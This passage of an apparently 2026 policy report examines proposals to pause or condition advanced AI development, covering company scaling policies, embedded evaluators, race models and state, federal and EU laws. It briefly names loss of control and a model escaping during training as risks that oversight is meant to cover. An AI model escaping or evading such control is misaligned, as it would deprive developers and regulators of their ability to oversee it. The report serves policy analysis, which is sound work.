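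Bostrom supports some pauses. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers can learn far more from the real system than from guesses about it. This nearly reverses the letter's standard, which applies before anyone builds the system. His approach works only if a finished but unreleased superintelligence is safe to study. He thinks a rule that allows development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria would be hard to write precisely enough.

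### What if rivals build it first?

A standard is also applied unevenly if some developers follow it and others don't. Henry Kautz, commenting on Aaronson's post, predicted that a moratorium would cut off funding for AI research in the United States and Europe for years "while China kept charging ahead". The institute replied in 2023 that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control.

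*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), supports the first part of that answer, at least in a model. Gan assumes that the country in second place is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore stop for six months and still be ahead, but it could not stop for as long as the letter's standard might require. Gan also finds that when the follower keeps racing, some safety rules that lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe raise the world's overall risk of one, because the two countries end up equally advanced when AI is most dangerous.

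The argument that a rival will build powerful AI anyway does not show that building it first is safe. Suppose a rival will build a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If another country first builds a system with a 10% chance and uses it to stop the rival from building, the risk is halved. If it can't stop the rival, there are two dangerous systems, and the total risk rises to 28%, assuming the two risks are independent. Anyone who wants to build first therefore needs evidence that their system is safer and that it would stop the rival's. Evidence that the system is safer is much of what the letter's standard already requires.

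A country with a lead could use it to come closer to meeting the standard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can finish a year late. The laboratory spends the first months using all its computers for safety research, then catches up on development with a smaller share of them, because it has more computers by then. Even if safety research is barely productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers would get no service for two years but would lose only 13% of the value over five years. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, and even an 8% chance of permanently losing control is far from manageable.

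Applying the standard to everyone would be fairer but harder to arrange, because each country in a joint pause would have a reason to cheat. Talking about the danger may also speed up the race. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that describing AI as all-powerful makes governments want it more.

In his paper on agreements, Gan calculates how long two countries could keep such a pause going. Computers keep improving while both sides wait, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster each month. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start but under 6 after two years, and the inspections needed to deter cheating become more expensive. In his example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. The limit rises to about 25 months if both countries do matching safety research and can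 verify it, and to about 32 if inspections cost half as much. If inspections cost twice as much, neither country would agree to pause.

These dates depend on invented payoffs and could easily be wrong by years. But the letter's standard has no deadline, and Lifland expects the safety work to take many years. To meet the standard together, two rivals would first have to make inspections cheap.

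## Company promises to stop when risks cannot be held down

AI companies wrote rules for themselves without waiting for treaties or inspectors. Most of these rules are promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company won't go further until it has safeguards to match. The promises are narrower than the letter's standard because they cover a short list of catastrophes and mostly leave out whether a model's effects will be positive. The company that wants to go ahead is also usually the one that judges whether it has met the condition.

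### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds also made the broadest of these promises. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the copy of the text in the AGORA database, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

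As written, this is close to the letter's standard. It covers development as well as release, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a company that can't tell how large the risk is can't justify calling it low enough. Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu all agreed to it, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

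The promise is much weaker in practice because each company chooses its own threshold and tests. One company might judge the risk intolerable if a model gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, while another might do so only if the model could design the weapon alone. The commitments also set no standard of proof and no penalty for breaking them. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Bengio welcomed the commitments but thought they would need to be backed by regulation.

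### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic had already published a more detailed promise in September 2023, six months after the letter. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required a higher level for more dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could help people who had basic training make biological weapons would need strong filters on its answers and better protection against theft.

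The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise, worded as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

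The promise had its main test in May 2025, over the biological risk from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had stronger safeguards ready, so it didn't have to pause. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop those safeguards, and this seems to be a success.

But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but a promise is less reassuring if the company can amend it shortly before it applies.

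In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits to smaller lapses. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also had no good way to show the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in effective computation. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal. The next version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. In March 2025 the company also gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

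Each change had a plausible explanation, and some versions also added requirements. But in several cases where Anthropic found a rule hard to follow, it changed the rule instead of slowing its model development.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December.

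Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the American government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness and growth. Third, the higher safety levels might require measures no company could take alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

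Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the collective action problem behind all three. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition".

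The first reason is hard to reconcile with the letter's standard, which treats ambiguous tests as a reason to wait. Anthropic did add safeguards when its tests were ambiguous. It complained that unclear evidence did not persuade other companies or governments to act. This explains well why its example did not spread, but it is a poor reason for Anthropic to require less evidence that risks are manageable.

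Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer of the most capable models should have a strong argument that users, people who steal the model, its own staff and the model itself will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

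The company publishes a report on the risks of its own models every three to six months and explains whether the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If their argument relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board.

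An appendix still contains two promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have plausibly helped double the overall rate of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
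- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. The first may never apply. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed a year to make the case for safety, its promise would lapse about eight months before that case was ready.

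It is also hard to tell when a model becomes "highly capable". In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. The policy's second test is very similar, but it measures overall ability and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In July, Anthropic had also clarified that steady progress would not meet the test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

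Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but every company has that freedom with or without a written policy.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic argues that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but chose to be open instead.

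That defence has some merit, since Anthropic never, as far as is publicly known, trained or released a model that its policy told it to hold back. But people valued the promise because it was supposed to apply later, when stopping would be expensive, so withdrawing it when that time seemed near has much the same effect as breaking it.

### What happens if a rival moves first

Anthropic was not alone in making exceptions for competition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. All three later added exceptions to those conditions. Even before that change, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic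 would then add little to the total risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep them stronger than the other developer's.

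The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer than OpenAI's clause. It says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The reasoning is similar, since safeguards do society less good if only one developer has them. But OpenAI's clause has a trigger and requires an announcement, so outsiders could at least find out that the company had used it.

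| Promise | What the company must show | Before which step | Who judges | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Remaining risk is below its own thresholds | Further development, deployment | The company | It stops |
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Safeguards match the model's abilities | Training, deployment | The company | It pauses |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | Benefits justify the remaining risk | No fixed step, with reports every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | It must delay only in two scenarios |
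| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Release, and also development for the most dangerous models | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | It holds the model back, unless a rival's release leads it to lower the bar |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A safety case is adequate for each dangerous ability | General release | An internal governance body | It holds the model back, but may depend on what others do |

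These exceptions make more sense for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds fairly little risk, because the criminal needs only one. With loss of control, a second dangerous model adds its own risk to that of the first, so a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for a company to weaken the controls on its own model.

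### Why promises made alone weaken

A company can want a pause and still refuse to pause alone. Suppose a six-month delay would cost it $10 billion if its rivals kept selling new models, but $2 billion if everyone waited. If its directors would pay up to $5 billion to avoid the danger, they would wait with the others but not alone. If every company reasons this way and expects the others to go ahead, nobody waits, although they would all prefer a general delay.

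A promise of the form "we will wait if you do" could solve this, but only if each company can see what the others are doing. Anthropic's second surviving promise has roughly that form, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

Amodei believes competition can also push companies toward safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". There is some evidence for it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first policy.

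Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he thinks, the safety gains do not justify the race to superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company can set an example without leading.

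The race to the top also seems to work best for practices that rivals can copy without losing much business, such as a filter against weapons questions. Rivals would lose far more by copying a six-month pause, and any that didn't pause would gain customers from the company that did.

### Promises to slow down together

By 2026 Anthropic was putting more emphasis on collective restraint. In June it proposed giving developers a coordinated option to pause. That month Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions facing AI to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

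Anthropic could take only the first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan on its own, and it immediately committed to doing so. It would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei considered this essential for checking any promise to slow down, because the evaluators could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Common rules for companies in democracies would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

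A company following the plan would take long enough to make its models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are, but the plan's outline does not specify what happens if the outsiders aren't convinced.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House called "Super Intelligence". It has four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and supervision by the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that ignored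 it would therefore face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

The accord could still matter, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation. Amodei welcomed it because it encouraged the whole industry to take steps like his embedded evaluators. But controls, audits and board supervision are ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. They don't commit companies to stop if it is, so on that point the accord falls short of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

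### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic brought in its first embedded evaluators in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that six METR employees would have access like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The outsiders now working inside the company include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

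OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The agreed scope is a limitation, because an assessor allowed to study only a model's behaviour in tests might never see how the company monitors the model in daily use.

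These arrangements are better than a company assessing itself. In November, the month of Anthropic's stock market debut, METR published its finding that AI was speeding up the company's progress. This gave the public a number relevant to whether Anthropic's promises to delay should apply. It doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator wanted to publish a finding that could stop a profitable release.

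The evaluators can warn people but have no power to hold a model back. Anthropic's policy also provides for separate reviews of its risk reports by outside reviewers with no financial ties to the company. These reviewers may publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information. Anthropic must get such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the company judges that a report covers a highly capable model and has had important information removed from its public version.

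### A pause by another name

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

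Some of the details come surprisingly close to the letter's standard. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before selling it. Amodei suggests two ways of pacing frontier development. One is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which would be a pause for any company that had not made those improvements. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to the other option, limiting the computing power used for AI research.

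The principles are less clear about the burden of proof. A rule that blocks a model until its safeguards improve requires the developer to supply the evidence. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", which might require a regulator to prove the risk. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, the second rule would allow a model that the first would block.

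Lifland supports giving the government this power, since he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. But he expects endless disputes over whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing risk is immature. For now he would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research and development, because computing power is easier to argue about than safety.

### Models that companies have held back

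Companies have sometimes delayed a model over safety. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed to run more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. It released the model about a month later.

Anthropic has reported delays at three different steps in 2026. It paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not good enough. It limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. And on 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but ABC News and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) both report that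 it applies to pretraining.)

The last delay is the closest any of these companies has come to the letter's wording, because it happened before the model existed. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

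Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. Lifland's group estimates that it will set back dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when training begins.

The same group expects more from a second measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would delay it by about two months. Häggström thought the offer so small that he revised his analogy of a car in fog to say that Amodei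 was proposing to slow from 90 km/h to about 85, not to 50. If self-improvement took six more generations of models, as he optimistically assumes, the waits would add up to 84 days.

The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't see a short delay as a disaster. They might react differently to a year's delay, which would be the real test of a promise to stop.

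Anthropic's policy once required it to pause training under certain conditions, but it is not publicly known to have paused while that requirement was in force. Nine months after dropping the requirement, it delayed training. The summer's break-ins, faster progress and criticism from safety researchers probably influenced that decision more than any written promise did. More than 100 protesters had also gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A delay that depends on such pressure can end when the pressure ends, and in January Anthropic itself will decide whether it has made enough progress to begin training.

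## Bills, laws and lawsuits that place the burden of proof

Since 2024, legislators have been trying to write a law that would stop AI companies from deciding for themselves whether their systems' risks are manageable. The strictest American bills have failed or stalled, and the laws that passed mostly require disclosure. Europe lets each developer judge its own risks but gives a regulator the power to check that judgment.

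### Hawaii's "affirmative proof of safety"

Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came before the state Senate in January, is the state bill closest to the letter's standard. It would have barred anyone from deploying an AI product in the state without first giving a new state office "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety". The bill cited the open letters of 2023 and included a strong precautionary principle, which would have required regulation whenever an activity created a substantial possible risk, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

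The bill would also have given developers of products with higher potential risk "a higher burden of proof". In this report's terms, that is a higher standard of proof, because the developer had the burden in every case.

Unlike the letter's standard, it applied at deployment, so a company could have trained any system it liked. It also covered every AI product, not just powerful ones. It used the federal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition covers spam filters and websites that recommend films.

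The drafters didn't define "safety" or "affirmative proof", and they left the amount of the fine blank. The main clause has "prior written approval" in its heading, but it only requires the developer to submit its proof. It includes no procedure or deadline for the office to accept or reject that proof.

Douglas Murdock, Hawaii's chief information officer, opposed SB2572 in written testimony for a hearing on 15 February 2024 (Murdock, 2024). According to LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024), a Senate committee deferred the bill that day, less than four weeks after its introduction. A similar House bill lasted longer, but only because its first committee removed the requirement for proof. University of Hawaii's *Legislature tackles artificial intelligence* describes the amended bill as a plan for a working group. A 2026 bill reused the original wording (Hawaii Legislature, 2026).

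The *Reason* magazine article *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* argues that such a rule makes inventors prove that a product will "never ever cause anyone anywhere harm", and so amounts to "Never do anything for the first time." This exaggerates, because a rule that demands stronger proof for riskier products must accept weaker proof for safer ones, though the makers of millions of harmless products would still have had to file something.

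A small state is also a poor place for such a rule. Hawaii has about 1.4 million people, and many companies would probably have stopped selling there rather than prepare the proof. The bill could have deprived residents of AI's benefits without protecting them from a dangerous system trained in another state.

### Sanders's pause and ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont first tried to slow AI by limiting data centre construction. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The draft text quotes the 2023 letter. Only Congress could end the moratorium, regardless of what developers proved.

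In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas made a much broader proposal. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The pause would last until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

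So the pause would end when an institution was ready, whether or not anyone had learned how to make AI safe. Everyone could tell when that condition had been met, unlike the letter's condition that "we are confident". But the length of the pause would depend heavily on who ran the agency. Regulators who wanted the pause to end could adopt weak rules in the first month, and a Congress that wanted it to continue could refuse to fund the agency.

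Unlike the letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence sets no conditions for going ahead, so no evidence would be enough to allow development. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

A permanent ban needs a careful definition, and the bill's definition of superintelligence is very broad. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that only matches people at a broad range of tasks is closer to AGI than to superintelligence as most people use the word. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If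 he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale, and the new agency would then have to supervise its destruction.

The penalties also complicate the burden of proof. A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. An agency that grants approvals can make the applicant prove its case, but a prosecutor must prove an engineer's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the system was superintelligent as the law defines it. The same uncertainty that would stop a company from getting approval would therefore help its engineers in a criminal court.

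Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won back control in November, but if the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

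### The three versions of SB 1047

California came closer than Hawaii or Washington to making developers accountable for their models' risks before anyone was hurt. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It concerned "critical harms" such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. By the summer it covered only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train and cost over $100 million to train.

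Wiener weakened the developer's central duty twice before the final vote.

| Version | What the developer had to do | What happened if the evidence was inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | It could still train, but with extra security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan |
| Spring and summer 2024 | Provide "reasonable assurance" of safety | It could not honestly give the assurance |
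| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks | It could go ahead if it had been careful enough and no unreasonable risk remained |

The bill's February version applied before training, as the letter's standard does. The developer would have made what the bill called a positive safety determination, leaving a margin for error and for later improvements to the model. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still have trained the model under extra duties. It would have had to withhold the finished model only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

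It was easier for a developer to give "reasonable assurance" than to determine that a model had no dangerous ability. Under Wiener's amendments, it required neither full nor practical certainty. But it was still a claim about the model that the developer needed evidence to support.

"Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct. The term comes from negligence law, where a court asks what a sensible person would have done in the same position. The model in the earlier example passed its tests but still had a 7% chance of being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody could reasonably exclude that danger, and few people would call a 93% chance that the model lacked this ability an assurance when so many lives are at stake. But if the company had used the best tests available and added the usual safeguards, it could plausibly argue that it had taken reasonable care.

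The August version kept a separate rule against releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court might have found a 7% risk unreasonable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. So the change to reasonable care lightened the developer's duty but did not remove it.

Under every version of Wiener's bill, the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court. But the early drafts first required a developer to certify its compliance to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury. Wiener's August amendments removed both the agency and the threat of perjury. They also let the state seek penalties before anyone was harmed only in cases such as an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes.

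Reason quotes two critics of the bill. Adam Thierer, who argues generally for "innocent until proven guilty", considered the bill egregiously bad. Jeremy Howard, a deep learning researcher, compared an AI model to a word processor or web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm.

Howard's point would be decisive against a law that required a guarantee, but it is weaker against one that required reasonable care, which carmakers also owe to people they have never met. Reason also warned that developers might face criminal penalties if someone else misused their model, but the main criminal risk in the early drafts was perjury, for lying to the state about the model.

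The legislature passed the final version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to cover. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one might do only trivial work. He said he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

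His stated reasons do not show whether he would have signed a bill that imposed the same duty but had different coverage. Prominent Democrats in Congress and some of the largest AI companies had lobbied against the bill he vetoed, so he may also have had reasons he did not state.

### Europe lets the developer decide, then checks

The European Union has gone further than any American government in linking AI development to a judgement about risk. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control or large-scale help with biological weapons. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that describes one way to comply.

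Under the code's safety chapter, a provider first sets criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. It then assesses the model, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risks meet its criteria. It may continue development, sale or use only if they do. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and assess the risks again.

Like the letter's standard, this one applies during development as well as at release, and a provider that can't judge the risk to be acceptable isn't supposed to continue. But the provider sets the criteria and makes the decision, as it does under the Seoul commitments. A company that considers a 5% chance of disaster acceptable could follow the procedure and still go ahead.

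Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code is backed by a regulator. Providers must send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information and run its own tests. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. A company that chose a lax criterion would have to defend it to the AI Office.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. If the provider of a model with systemic risk doesn't follow the code, it must still show in some other adequate way that it complies with the law, so the burden of proof stays on the provider.

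The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Act gave the Commission no power to fine these providers until a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

By December 2026 the Commission had held its main enforcement powers for only four months. The strictness of the European rule will depend on what happens when the AI Office first disagrees with a company about whether a risk is acceptable. To impose a fine, the Commission must prove that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so much of the burden then moves back to the Commission.

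### Laws that mainly require disclosure

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

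SB 53 doesn't require a developer to show that its model is safe. A company could publish a safety framework that tolerates very high risk, follow it exactly, and release a model whose report describes alarming risks.

But the law gives some force to the companies' own promises. A large developer must follow its published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can still weaken its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but if it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

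The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and replace much of the text with rules based on SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

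Amodei, whose company Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois, defends this approach in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to control them easily. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for better laws later.

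Casper and colleagues make much the same argument for process rules. It is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it runs into the Collingridge dilemma. A government that waits for clear evidence avoids regulating a technology before it understands the effects, but risks acting only when the technology is too entrenched to control easily. By June, Amodei himself thought policy was at least a year behind the technology.

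### Amodei's proposal to treat AI like aircraft

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He said his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had proved the danger was real by showing that frontier models could find serious weaknesses in other people's software. He now wanted the United States to regulate frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

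Under his proposal, a qualified outside organisation would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model.

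The comparison with aircraft suggests a heavy burden on the developer. An American aircraft maker can't sell a new design until it has shown the FAA that the design meets the safety rules, and it doesn't get a certificate if its tests are inconclusive. Amodei likewise writes that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety".

His specific measures are less strict. They let the government block a model "if it is determined" to present unacceptable risks. A model with unclear test results couldn't be sold under the first rule, because it hasn't met a high standard of safety, but it could be under the second, because nobody has determined that its risks are unacceptable. Legislators would have to choose between the two rules, and for the most dangerous models this choice could matter more than the rest of the proposal.

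Amodei's plan also applies mainly at release, so it would do little about a model that escaped during training or testing. He accepted that stronger measures might be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. By November he wanted companies to assess risks before training as well.

### A year of federal bills

Congress had older proposals to work from, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would fine developers that refused to cooperate at least $1 million a day.

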